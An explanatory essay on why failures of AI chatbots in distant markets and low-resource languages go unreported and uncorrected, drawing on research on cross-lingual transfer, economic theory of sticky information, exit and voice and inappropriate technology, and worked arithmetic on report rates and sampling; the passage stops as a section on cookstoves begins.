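# Feedback gaps when AI models are deployed far from the people who build them

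## What a feedback gap is and how AI models reach distant users

A feedback gap is a break in the steps that should lead from a product's failure in use to its correction. Any product whose designers live far from its users can have one. AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a recent case. A few companies in a few cities train them, and people use them in almost every country, often in languages that nobody at the company reads. A model's developer is the company or group that trains it. Its deployer is the organisation that offers it to users, which may not be the developer. A market is a group of users who share a country, a language or a setting of use.

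### From a failure to its correction

In a hypothetical case, a parent in Kazakhstan asks a chatbot, in Kazakh, how much paracetamol syrup to give a feverish two-year-old. The chatbot answers 7.5 millilitres, a normal dose of a syrup with 120 milligrams of the drug in every 5 millilitres. But the nearby pharmacy sells one with 250 milligrams, so the child gets about twice the intended amount, several times a day. The developer had foreseen this danger and trained the model to ask for the strength on the label before naming a dose, but the training examples were in English. The model does ask when the question is in English, but not when it is in Kazakh, which nobody at the developer reads.

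The stronger syrup is a mismatch, meaning that the user's conditions differ from those the designer assumed. The missing question is misbehaviour, meaning something the developer did not intend and would correct if it knew. The feedback loop is the seven steps that lead from the bad answer to a correction that works for Kazakh-speaking parents.

1. The failure occurs. It may leave nothing for the later steps to work on, since the answer looks like any other and no error message appears. Tests before release missed it because they included neither the Kazakh question nor the stronger syrup.
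2. The user notices. Harm from too much paracetamol can take a day or more to show, and a parent may well blame the fever.
3. The user reports it. Even a suspicious parent may only tell the pharmacist, or find a complaint form in English, or expect nothing to come of complaining.
4. The report arrives. If a local health service runs the chatbot on a rented model, the complaint goes to the health service and may stop there.
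5. The developer understands the report. Someone puts it through machine translation, looks up the dose for the syrup sold at home, finds 7.5 millilitres correct and closes the case.
6. The developer corrects the model. The repair competes with other work for staff and computing time, and it may take hold in English only.
7. Someone checks the correction in the same market. An engineer who repeats the question in English will see a good answer. It takes a Kazakh speaker who knows the local bottle to see a bad one.

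Each user who gets a bad answer is another chance for someone to notice it, report it and have the report reach the developer, so failures that affect more people are more likely to be reported. If one in a thousand affected people notices the bad answer, complains and reaches the developer, ten thousand people will produce about ten reports, which is plenty, but two hundred will most likely produce none. Understanding the problem, correcting it and checking the correction happen once for all users, so a single misreading can waste all ten reports. A developer can also look for failures itself, by testing the model or searching its usage records (stored conversations, ratings and technical logs). This doesn't rely on the parent, but somebody still has to decide to test in Kazakh, or recognise a dangerous sentence in a Kazakh log.

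### Why a lesson learned in English may stay there

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build models. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and learns to predict how a text continues. After wrong predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts act on one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering people.

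Post-training teaches the model how to respond to users. The model imitates examples of good answers, and people rate its own answers so that further training can reward the kind they prefer. The model would learn the rule about asking for the syrup's strength at this stage. Developers often also add a filter to the finished model to block harmful questions or answers. Such a filter, or training with the same purpose, is called a safeguard. Once the model is in use, developers usually fix faults with more post-training or by connecting the model to a database of recent facts, and seldom repeat pre-training.

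English accounts for around half of all websites, according to Context's *Lack of African language AI tools deepens digital divide*. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how large its share of training text is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on what they disclose, and at most two had published the mix of languages in their data. Low-resource languages are those with little digital text and few datasets for training or testing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists weaker performance in these languages among the known limits of current systems.

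It would be natural to assume that a model fluent in two languages knows the same things in both. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this by inventing 2,048 facts (one concerned a company that sells silver-plated bicycles) and planting them in the training text of new bilingual models, each fact appearing between zero and 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted a line to the results:

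accuracy in language A = α + β_A × (appearances in A) + β_B × (appearances in B) + error

The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much one appearance of a fact in the foreign language helps, relative to one in the native language. It is 100% if the languages share all their knowledge and zero if they share none. An English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9%, so a hundred appearances of a fact in the foreign language helped about as much as one in the native language. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%.

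The cause was that languages with different scripts have few tokens in common. Tokens are the numbered fragments of words that models read. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers, the score was again indistinguishable from zero. Translating Arabic word by word into English tokens before training raised the score to 12.6%. These research models are much smaller than commercial ones, and the larger of them shared more, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT. But the barrier appears during pre-training, before developers begin to shape a model's behaviour.

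Evidence on whether English training changes a model's behaviour in other languages varies by task. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), preference training in English also made models write less toxic text in other languages. Earlier studies reviewed in the same paper found that English training carried over for summarising, damaged question answering in other languages, and gave limited protection against malicious requests outside English, even in Chinese. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), English-only training did not make models reliably refuse harmful requests in other languages, though safety training transferred more easily between related languages such as Polish and Czech. Correlational evidence in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests this is partly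 because prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the patterns that English safety training forms inside the models.

*One Anchor for All* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that safety training on English data alone did improve behaviour in languages the training had left out. But the method first locates the "neurons" (small processing units) that matter for safety in several languages at once, then adjusts only those. Carry-over between languages therefore looks achievable for developers who aim for it, but it is much less safe to assume it will happen by default.

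Corrections made in English can also fail to carry over to other languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, changed single facts in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, by directly altering selected weights using only the English version of each fact. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. With one of the better methods, on one set of facts, that happened in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but in 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. Making the English edit stronger would not have closed the gap, because the change required for Hindi points largely in a different direction inside the model, and an edit computed from English alone does not contain it. An engineer who checked these edits only in English would have missed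 the failures in other languages. Developers usually repair products by further training rather than by editing selected weights directly, so the exact figures may not apply to those products.

### Four routes to the user

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer and the parent deal with each other directly, but they do so only through the developer's own app. Someone who uses ChatGPT has an account with OpenAI, and a complaint made in the app goes to the company that can retrain the model. Language is the main remaining obstacle, and it is growing. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese were among the fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT in June 2026, according to OpenAI data reported by Search Engine Journal.

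A developer can also sell access through a programming interface, which lets another company's software send questions to the model and receive answers. That company, the deployer, chooses the name users see, writes standing instructions for the model and handles complaints. Users may not know who developed the model. Often there is hardly a user at all. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that 77% of the traffic it sampled from interface customers consisted of tasks handed over for the model to complete, compared with about half in its own app. When software passes answers directly to other software, fewer people can notice a bad one.

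Renting the model from another company's cloud adds a further party. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts models from many developers, and many customers choose this kind of service to keep their data private. AWS's *Data retention* page states that it does not share customers' prompts or the model's outputs with the developer. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to a few recent Claude models, but Amazon's own staff carry it out. If a Kazakh health service rented a model this way, both its own helpdesk and Amazon would be between the parent and the people who trained the model.

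The longest chains begin with downloaded weights. Five of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues scored release their leading model with open weights, so anybody can download it and run it without the developer. Context reported that Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan health technology firm, adapted Meta's Llama 3 into a Swahili model for a text-message service for mothers. According to eHealth Africa, its partner in Nigeria, Jacaranda has also extended the model to Hausa and Yoruba for a pilot with 25,000 mothers in Kano State, who enrol through a local network of hospitals and clinics. A mother in Kano who got a wrong answer would turn to the helpdesk or the clinic. Meta might never hear of the error, and if it did, it could not easily tell whether the fault came from its own training or from Jacaranda's additions. A developer also cannot recall weights once they are released. It can publish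 a better version, but each deployer must then choose to adopt it and adapt it again.

One advantage of this chain is that Jacaranda is much closer to its users than Meta is and can retrain its own copy of the model. It may therefore be able to find and fix some failures without involving Meta, but then others who use the same model don't benefit from what Jacaranda learned.

### Four kinds of distance

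"Far away" can mean several things, and they do not always go together.

Geographic distance is the most obvious kind. Of the 13 developers in the transparency index, nine have their headquarters in the United States, two in China, one in France and one in Israel, while nearly four-fifths of Claude app use is outside the United States. A local office can reduce this distance. OpenAI (2026) announced a team in São Paulo for Brazil, one of ChatGPT's three largest markets. It named businesses, software developers, researchers and public institutions as partners, but this does not show whether the team also hears from ordinary users.

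Linguistic distance is the gap between the languages users write in and those the developer's staff can read and judge. Machine translation only partly closes this gap, because a translated complaint loses its tone, the local drug names and the sense of what a local speaker would find odd.

Institutional distance means that the developer has little to do with the clinics, pharmacies, schools, regulators and associations around the user. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A health test translated flawlessly from English into an Indian language could still omit the questions about tuberculosis that Indian users would ask. They add that technology companies consult outside experts only sporadically, often as an afterthought, so people who could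 point out the omission may have no one to report it to.

Users are commercially distant from a developer when they bring in less money than other users. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports that almost 90% of the roughly 900 million users live outside the United States and Canada, and that they are worth far less to advertisers. For comparison, it cites Pinterest, which earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere.

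A user in Tokyo may be far from a Californian developer in language but quite close commercially, while a nurse in Lagos who writes in English is close in language but far in the other three respects. Comparing such users can help identify which kind of distance causes the feedback gap. If language were the only cause, the nurse's complaints should be handled nearly as well as a Californian's.

### Three explanations for an uncorrected failure

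A developer may leave a failure uncorrected because it doesn't know about it. It may also have the information but not see its relevance, like the employee who looked up the wrong syrup. Or it may understand the problem but have little reason to act, because the market brings in little money and nobody there can put pressure on it. These cases look the same from outside, because the model keeps giving the same answer whether or not the parent complains.

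The three explanations predict different things. If developers lack information, giving it to them should lead to a correction fairly soon, whatever the market is worth. If they misread the information, their files should contain reports that somebody wrongly dismissed, and hiring people who know the market should change the outcome even if the reports coming in stay the same. If they lack a reason to act, more information should do little by itself, and corrections should depend on revenue, publicity or the law. Dates therefore matter a great deal, especially the date when someone at the developer first understood the problem.

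Model developers would already struggle to claim they don't know about the general problem. Bhatia and colleagues recount that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, developers received a set of voluntary commitments that included testing in many languages. Developers may still not know about a particular failure, such as the 7.5 millilitres in Kazakh. That ignorance can be partly a choice, since a company that expects little revenue from Kazakh speakers has little reason to employ anyone who would find the failure.

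## Theory: why news of failures does not reach designers

Economists and management scholars were studying such choices decades before chatbots existed. Eric von Hippel, of MIT's business school, argued that knowledge about use is hard to transfer from users to designers. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that dissatisfied customers who have an alternative tend to leave without saying why. If either explanation fits a particular failure, making it easier for users to tell designers about it should help to get it corrected. Economists who study "inappropriate technology" are more pessimistic, arguing that designers may know all about poorer users and still design for richer ones.

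### Knowledge that is expensive to move

Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending it takes to get it to a given place, in a form that a given person there can use. Reduced to its premises, his argument is this:

1. Designing a product takes two kinds of knowledge together: what users need, which starts out with the users, and what the technology can do, which starts out with the manufacturer.
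2. Knowledge of what users need is often sticky.
3. People who solve problems try to keep the cost of moving information low, much as a firm builds its factory where transport will cost least.
4. So, other things being equal, they will tend to do the work where the sticky information is, which is often among the users.

Von Hippel gives several reasons to believe the second premise. People often cannot state what they know. Swimmers stay afloat partly because they never empty their lungs completely, but few of them know this. The receiver may also lack the background to use the information, like an artist interested in fractals who gets a program written for mathematicians. And nobody knows in advance which details will matter. One scientist described how hard it is to copy a gravity-wave detector when its builder forgets to mention that the technician always weighs down the glued parts with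 a copy of *Physical Review*.

The concentration of the paracetamol in the hypothetical Kazakh case is sticky information for this last reason. "250 mg/5 ml" is easy to send, but nobody at the developer knows to ask for it, and the parent has no reason to think it worth mentioning. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre found much the same when they studied failing factory machines.

Von Hippel cites a 1977 study by the economist David Teece of 26 projects that moved technology between countries. Transferring the know-how, as distinct from the machines and blueprints, accounted for 19% of project costs on average, with a range of 2% to 59%. But the firms in those projects were deliberately transferring know-how, and both sides cooperated. User complaints travel in the other direction, usually with nobody paid to pass them on, so Teece's figures are only indirect evidence about feedback.

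Problem-solving can move back and forth between designers and users instead of moving to the users permanently, as in a case that von Hippel takes from a study of Danish food producers. A British retail chain asked a Danish bakery for a frozen unbaked cake, meant for a kind of social gathering that Danes do not hold. The bakery sent prototypes, the chain's test kitchen baked and tasted them, and the bakery adjusted the recipe. This took five revised versions and three months. The two sides exchanged only cakes and comments, so the bakers never had to understand the gathering. Von Hippel argues that this works only if what the two sides exchange is easier to transfer than the knowledge behind it. A developer could meet the same condition by sending draft answers to Kazakh nurses and asking them to mark the bad ones.

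When even going back and forth costs too much, firms may divide the task so that each side needs only its own knowledge. Makers of custom computer chips used to design each chip from a customer's description, build an expensive prototype and wait for the customer to tell them what was wrong with it. Later they built their knowledge of manufacturing into software that let customers design the custom part themselves.

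Von Hippel explains why the manufacturer's knowledge became portable rather than the customers'. Suppose *n* customers each have a different problem. Solving all of them requires the manufacturer's knowledge *n* times, but each customer's knowledge only once. The gain from making the manufacturer's knowledge easy to move is therefore *n* times as large as the gain from doing the same for any one customer's. A manufacturer with many customers will tend to invest in tools that let customers adapt the product themselves. Jacaranda's Swahili version of Llama fits this pattern quite well. But a customer who can repair a local copy no longer needs to explain the fault to the manufacturer.

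The main difficulty with the argument is that stickiness is partly a choice. Von Hippel accepts that firms can reduce it, as airlines and hotels did when they put their timetables and bookings into online databases. He deliberately counts every cause of high cost as stickiness, including a receiver who lacks the right tools and an owner who charges for access, because he wants to study the effects whatever the cause. This makes the concept a poor guide to why a developer left a failure uncorrected, since it does not distinguish a company that could not learn of the failure from one that would not pay to learn of it. By his definition, Kazakh complaints are very sticky for a company with nobody who reads Kazakh, although hiring one such person would make them much less so.

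Language models have made some of this information easier to transfer. They translate, and Anthropic's Clio system uses them to group and summarise users' conversations. But this only helps with what users type, and von Hippel's argument seems strongest for knowledge they leave out, such as the strength of a syrup that a parent never mentions.

### Customers who leave without complaining

Even if passing on information took no effort, somebody would still have to send it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman wrote that when a product gets worse, customers can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain to the people responsible, which he called voice.

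The idea came from a puzzle about the Nigerian railways in the 1960s. Farmers in the north grew groundnuts some 800 miles from the ports, and rail should have suited such a bulky cargo over that distance. Yet the railways performed so badly that lorries took much of the trade, and the railways did not improve despite years of this competition.

Hirschman argued that the lorries had removed the pressure on the railways to improve. A trader with a rotting consignment could spend months petitioning railway officials, with no guarantee of success, or could hire a lorry. Those who cared most about good service had the most to gain from switching, so the railways lost the customers who would have complained loudest if they had had no alternative. The lost revenue might have alarmed the managers, but they could count on the national treasury to cover the deficit.

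The argument holds only if leaving is easier than complaining, the people who leave include those who would have complained most effectively, and losing their business does not hurt the supplier much. Even when the loss does hurt, the supplier learns less from a departure than from a complaint, because a departure shows that something is wrong but not what.

Users can leave a chatbot more easily than a railway, and their departure can be harder for the developer to see. A parent who distrusts one answer about medicine may go back to asking the pharmacist and keep using the chatbot for homework. The account stays active, and the developer loses only a few conversations on one subject. Growth also hides departures, because new users can easily outnumber those who give up in a fast-growing market such as the one for ChatGPT in Kazakh. Hirschman also noticed that several firms whose products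 share a fault may exchange dissatisfied customers, so that none of them sees its sales fall. This could happen to chatbot developers if several of their models learned caution about doses only in English.

An economist might reply that exit is usually an excellent signal. A company that depends on sales has to find out why they are falling, and it can ask the customers who left. The threat of leaving also gives complaints some force, whereas a monopolist can ignore customers who have nowhere else to go. Hirschman accepted much of this. He thought exit works when losing revenue hurts the firm and enough customers stay long enough for it to recover. The railways were a special case because the treasury paid for their mistakes.

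The reply is convincing for paying customers, since a developer will certainly call a Japanese company that cancels a large contract. It is much less convincing for people who use a chatbot for free, as most ChatGPT users do. When one of them leaves, the developer loses little or no revenue and no longer has to pay for that person's computing. The effect on the developer's accounts is much like the effect on those of the Nigerian railways, although no treasury is involved.

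Customers who do complain may complain to somebody with a reason not to pass the complaint on. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017) describes an experiment on a similar problem, which Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues ran among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. They invented a less wasteful way of cutting the panels of a ball and gave it to a random selection of firms. Nearly all the firms stood to gain, yet after 15 months few were using it. The researchers suspected the pay system. Firms paid their cutters and printers by the piece, so these workers gained nothing from saving material, and the new method slowed them down at first. They had a reason to tell the owner that it was no good, and the owner, who did not do the cutting, depended on their word. In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings if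 they could show, with the owner watching, that they had mastered the method. Adoption rose significantly. According to J-PAL's summary of the same title, neither the ability of employees and managers nor the size of the firm explained who adopted. The bonus may have worked in two ways, since it rewarded the workers and let the owner see the method for himself. An organisation that runs a chatbot for a health ministry could have a similar reason to hold back bad news if its next contract depends on a successful pilot.

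### Designing for the richest market

Even if every complaint arrived and someone understood it, economists who write about inappropriate technology would still expect many products to suit poor countries badly.

The idea goes back to a 1969 article by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu 2014) explains and criticises it. Atkinson and Stiglitz thought it more realistic to assume that a technical advance improves the technique in use, and perhaps a few similar ones. Most economists of the time assumed that an advance raised output for everyone, however much machinery they used per worker. For example, a better mechanical harvester helps farmers who have harvesters but not a farmer with a sickle, even if the design is free.

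Frances Stewart applied this kind of reasoning to poor countries in *Inappropriate Technology* (1977). In *AT then and now* (2022), she recalled that 96% of research and development took place in developed countries and that the resulting technology reflected conditions there. Poor countries imported it, mostly through foreign investment, into small modern sectors that made Western products, mainly for elites. In 1970 industry employed 7% of workers in Ethiopia, 14% in Ghana and 15% in India. So a Western designer who listened to customers in Accra would have heard mostly from people who lived rather like customers in London.

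To explain how technology comes to favour the techniques of rich countries, Atkinson and Stiglitz emphasised learning by doing, in which people get better at what they already do. Acemoglu objects that this leaves out most of what rich countries contribute, which is deliberate research by companies that hope to profit from it.

If AI developers improved their models mainly by learning from use, a country with many users would get a better product even if those users paid little. Developers who choose what to improve by expected profit will put little effort into serving users who pay nothing, even when there are many of them.

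Acemoglu and Zilibotti (2001), in *Productivity Differences*, worked out the profit version. They divide the world into a rich North and a poor South, and machines into those for skilled workers and those for unskilled workers. Their main assumptions are that the North has a larger share of skilled workers, that all research happens there, that researchers invent whatever will earn the most, and that they earn nothing in the South, because firms there copy inventions without paying. (At the time, rich countries did account for over 90% of the world's research spending.) In the long run this gives

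N_H / N_L = Z × (H_north / L_north)

where N_H and N_L are the numbers of kinds of machine for skilled and unskilled workers, H_north and L_north are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers in the North, and Z is how much more productive a skilled worker is. The South does not appear in the equation. Nobody in this imaginary world is ignorant of Southern conditions, and better news from the South would change nothing, because no money depends on it.

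A country's output, leaving out some constants, is

output = [√(N_L × L) + √(N_H × Z × H)]²

where L and H are now that country's own workers. An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Let half of Northern workers and a tenth of Southern workers be skilled, and let Z be 1.5. Researchers will then invent three kinds of machine for skilled workers for every two for unskilled workers. If they had made the same number of inventions in the proportions that suited the South, Southern output would have been about 30% higher.

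Acemoglu and Zilibotti offer three kinds of evidence. The first is a comparison of two factories. In the early 1960s the American company Cummins arranged for partners in Japan and India to make the same truck engine. The Japanese plant soon matched American quality and costs, while costs at the Indian plant were 3.5 to 4.1 times as high, apparently because too few workers there had the skills to adapt the drawings and specifications. The comparison is useful because the two plants had the same designer, but they may have differed in many other ways.

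They also compared 27 industries in 22 countries. The theory predicts that poor countries will be less far behind in the industries that need the most skill than in those that need the least. Skilled workers are scarce in the South, so goods that need them are more expensive there, which raises productivity when it is measured by the value of output at local prices. Productivity in poor countries was 22% of the American level in the nine least skilled industries and 30% in the nine most skilled. This fits the prediction, but only eight of the countries were poor and the results within each group varied widely. The test is also indirect, because in the theory the mismatch lowers productivity in the industries in between, where the South uses unskilled workers for tasks that skilled workers perform in the North.

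Finally, Acemoglu and Zilibotti used data on schooling and capital to predict output per worker in poor countries. A standard economic model predicted about 41% of the American level. Theirs predicted about 28%, much closer to the actual figure of roughly a fifth. When they assumed that researchers designed for the average poor country, the prediction rose to 46%. They acknowledge that these numbers depend on how one measures skill and on assumptions about how easily one kind of worker can replace another. Still, the results suggest that the direction of research could matter a great deal for output in poor countries.

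The most questionable assumption is that innovators earn nothing in poor countries. Acemoglu and Zilibotti themselves call it "clearly unrealistic", since Northern companies do collect royalties and form partnerships there. Once they allow for such income, inventions shift towards the South's needs, but how far depends on how much buyers will pay, which may have little to do with how many buyers there are. Each Southern country would also prefer that others pay to attract suitable inventions, since it can then use them for free.

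AI developers earn some revenue almost everywhere, so the pure version of the theory cannot be right about them, but a weaker version may be. In the Pinterest figures mentioned earlier, one American user brings in as much revenue as 36 users outside the United States. A company with a similar ratio would have commercial grounds to give American and foreign users equal attention only if repairs for foreign users were very cheap or the foreign market were very large.

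Other economists doubt that the direction of research matters so much. They think the most important knowledge is useful nearly everywhere and spreads easily, so poor countries mainly need fewer obstacles to adopting it (as described in Moscona and Sastry, 2022, *Inappropriate Technology*). Some improvements to AI models are surely useful nearly everywhere too. A model that reasons better in general will probably answer more Kazakh questions correctly, though the evidence on safety training suggests that not everything carries over.

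Moscona and Sastry, whose data on crop pests support the inappropriate-technology side, add a cause besides money. Researchers find it easier to solve problems near home, where they have local knowledge and can test a seed in a nearby field. Either cause would lead them to focus on local pests, but the remedies differ. If the obstacle is revenue, somebody has to pay the developer or compel it to act. If the obstacle is a lack of local knowledge, von Hippel's argument also applies, and the developer may be willing to act once that knowledge is easy enough to get.

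### How many reports should arrive

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much news of failures a developer could expect even if nobody left quietly or lied. Suppose people have 200 million conversations a month with a chatbot, half of them in its main language and 2 million in a smaller language, L. One conversation in 10,000 contains a certain kind of failure, users notice half of these failures, and 2% of those who notice send a report. Staff understand 60% of the reports in the main language and 30% of those in L.

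| Each month | Main language | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Failures | 10,000 | 200 |
| Failures that users notice | 5,000 | 100 |
| Reports | 100 | 2 |
| Reports that staff understand | 60 | 0.6 |

If usable reports arrive independently at an average of 0.6 a month, the probability of a month with none is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. In the main language, where the average is 60 a month, that probability is e^(−60), which is practically zero.

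A month without a usable report is therefore much stronger evidence against a failure in the main language than in L. If a manager initially puts the probability that the failure exists at 50%, the manager can safely dismiss it after such a month in the main language, but in L the probability falls only to 35%.

Over a year the developer would receive about seven usable reports from L, which could be enough to reveal the failure if somebody noticed that they belonged together. Suppose the company opens an investigation whenever one kind of failure produces five usable reports in a month, whatever the language. This rule would practically always catch the failure in the main language, but in L it would catch it only about once in 2,500 months, or once in 200 years. A failure ten times as common would produce six usable reports a month from L and trigger an investigation in about seven months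 out of ten. The reporting system therefore mainly misses failures that are both rare and in small languages, and some rare failures are serious.

Better staff would help only partly. The main language produces a hundred times as many usable reports as L. Traffic accounts for a factor of 50, and how well staff understand the language accounts for the remaining factor of two. If staff understood L as well as they understand the main language, the average would rise to 1.2 usable reports a month, but 30% of months would still have none.

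### Looking for failures instead of waiting

The developer can also read a sample of conversations. If reviewers find no failures in *n* conversations, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the rule. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in the sample more than 95% of the time.

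To show that failures in L are rarer than one in 10,000, the developer must therefore read 30,000 conversations in L without finding a failure. Only 1% of all conversations are in L, so a random sample of all conversations must contain about 3 million to include 30,000 in L. Reading them at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours, more than fifty years of work for one person. If the developer instead draws the 30,000 directly from L, which is called oversampling, the reading takes 1,000 hours.

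A company that keeps its sample at 30,000 conversations and draws them in proportion to traffic will read about 300 in L. If all 300 are fine, it can rule out a failure rate in L above 1%, which is a hundred times the rate in the example. If all 30,000 are fine, it can correctly report an average failure rate below one in 10,000, but that average gives almost no information about the failure rate in L.

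With oversampling, review time depends on the number of languages instead of their share of traffic. Fifty languages would take 50,000 hours. A developer that ranks languages by revenue will probably stop partway down the list, and then Acemoglu and Zilibotti's argument applies to finding failures as well as fixing them. The same arithmetic applies within each language. If 1% of conversations in L are about doses of medicine, a sample of 30,000 contains about 300 of them, so finding no failures in those 300 rules out only a failure rate above 1% for such conversations.

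This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only a fraction *s* of failures, a clean sample limits *s* × *p* instead of *p*, and the upper limit on *p* becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). With *s* at 30%, a clean sample of 30,000 conversations rules out only failure rates above one in 3,000, and the developer would need 100,000 to rule out rates above one in 10,000. If *s* is zero, a clean sample of any size puts no limit on *p*.

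An average value of *s* can also mislead, because it doesn't show which failures reviewers miss. Reviewers who catch 30% of failures might have a 30% chance of catching each one, in which case reading more will eventually turn up every kind. Or they might always catch the same three kinds out of ten and never the other seven. For example, a reviewer who is fluent in Kazakh but has never bought the stronger syrup will accept "7.5 millilitres" however many conversations they read.

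An automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, could read all 2 million conversations in L, which would make sampling unnecessary. But it would still have some value of *s*, and it would raise false alarms. If it caught 30% of the failures and wrongly flagged 1% of the good answers, it would flag 60 real failures and about 20,000 good answers, and someone who reads L would have to sort them.

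The developer can measure *s* by planting known failures and counting how many the reviewers or the automated judge find. The count means little in L unless the planted failures resemble the real ones, so someone who knows the local pharmacy has to write them.

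## Measurements of crops, factory machines, stoves and water pumps

That calculation used invented reporting rates, and real ones are hard to find. But researchers have measured parts of the feedback loop for older technologies, usually while studying something else. Studies of factory machines bear on why testing misses failures, studies of stoves and pumps bear on what users notice and report, and studies of crops bear on which failures anyone tries to correct.

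### Why tests missed 22 problems in two factory machines

Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, traced what went wrong with two new machines that helped solder chips onto circuit boards at a large computer manufacturer. The factory puts solder paste on the board in dots that can be as small as a full stop. The profiler scanned the dots with a laser to check their size and position. The placer, a robot arm with a camera, set each chip down so that every metal leg rested on its own dot. An oven then melted the solder.

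The company had developed the machines for its own factories. When the research began, the profiler had been in use for 18 months and the placer for two years. Von Hippel and Tyre interviewed the people involved and listed all 27 problems that had appeared after installation, were serious enough to deserve repair and had a known cause. Users or developers had known about five of these beforehand but had not yet solved them. The other 22 surprised both groups, and factory staff noticed each one first.

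One surprise was that the colour of a circuit board could make the placer fail. The placer located itself by finding metal patterns on the board, so its camera had to distinguish the metal from the board's colour. Early in the project, the factory had sent the developers some sample boards, which happened to be green. The developers built the camera system around them, and it worked well in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory. The staff told the developers, who came to investigate and found that the failures occurred when the board was light yellow.

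The factory staff had known that boards varied in colour, but they had not mentioned it because they didn't know the developers would be interested, and the developers had not thought to ask. A longer list of questions might not have helped much, because a circuit board has a shape, a weight, a chemical composition, a flexibility and many other properties, any of which could matter to some machine. Colour became relevant only when the engineers decided to use a camera, and yellow only when they chose a camera and lighting that could not separate metal from a yellow background. The factory staff would have had to follow the design as it changed to know what was worth mentioning. This is sticky information, like the strength of the Kazakh syrup.

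Von Hippel and Tyre then asked where the information that could have prevented each surprise had been while the developers designed the machine.

| Where the information was during design | Surprises |
|---|---|
| In the factory, unknown to the developers | 5 |
| Known to the developers, who missed its relevance | 10 |
| Nowhere yet: users created it later, while working with the machine | 5 |
| Nowhere yet: other engineers created it later, by changing the production process | 2 |

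The yellow boards belong in the first row. The second row includes a problem with chips that slid sideways. The developers knew that the placer would press chips onto dots of solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory to avoid the expense of equipping it to meet the rules on hazardous materials. They assumed that the substitution would make no difference. In the factory, a leg that came down on the side of a dot pushed the chip out of place.

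Developers could not have discovered the problems in the last two rows by asking questions in advance. Operators of the placer found that they had to adjust chip positions very often, and typing in new coordinates each time was tedious. They discovered a quicker command several layers down in a menu and asked the developers to make it easier to reach. In another case, engineers working elsewhere on the production line thinned the plastic film on top of the boards for reasons unrelated to the profiler. More of the profiler's laser light then passed through the film and bounced off metal inside the board, and the measurements suddenly became unreliable. A chatbot could have the same problem if a pharmacy switches to a stronger syrup after the model's release.

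Fifteen of the 22 surprises had a cause that already existed during design, and in ten of those 15 the developers already had the relevant fact. This suggests that developers may miss the relevance of information more often than they lack it. But even if the 15 were a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-of-15 share would run from about 38% to 88%. They are not a random sample, because the list omits problems that went unnoticed or unexplained.

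The study mainly provides evidence about the start of the feedback loop, where testing before release fails to catch a mismatch. It can't show how often companies misread complaints, because this company had found the cause of every problem on the list. It also provides little evidence about developers with no reason to act, since this company was building machines for itself.

Conditions for feedback were unusually good. The users and developers worked for the same firm, engineers could visit the factory, and the failures were easy to see. Within a month of installation, staff noticed most of the mismatches that had existed from the start. Von Hippel and Tyre compare this to checking that a metal surface is flat by rubbing it against an inked steel block, which marks the high spots. Running the machine in the factory likewise turned a hidden mismatch into an obvious symptom. A chatbot that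 gives the wrong dose produces no such symptom, so a month of use may reveal much less.

Developers can look for mismatches before release by simulating the place of use more fully, hiring people who have seen similar products fail, or using parts that have already worked in the field. Von Hippel and Tyre expect developers to spend more on this when failure would cost them more, and give nuclear power plants as an example of heavy spending. The developers who used tape to save money might have bought the solder if a slipping chip could have done the company more harm.

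### Stoves that worked in the laboratory

A factory worker can see that a machine has stopped, but it is harder for people who cook on a smoky stove to tell whether a new one helps them. A trial in the Indian state of Orissa shows that their reports can be very wrong.

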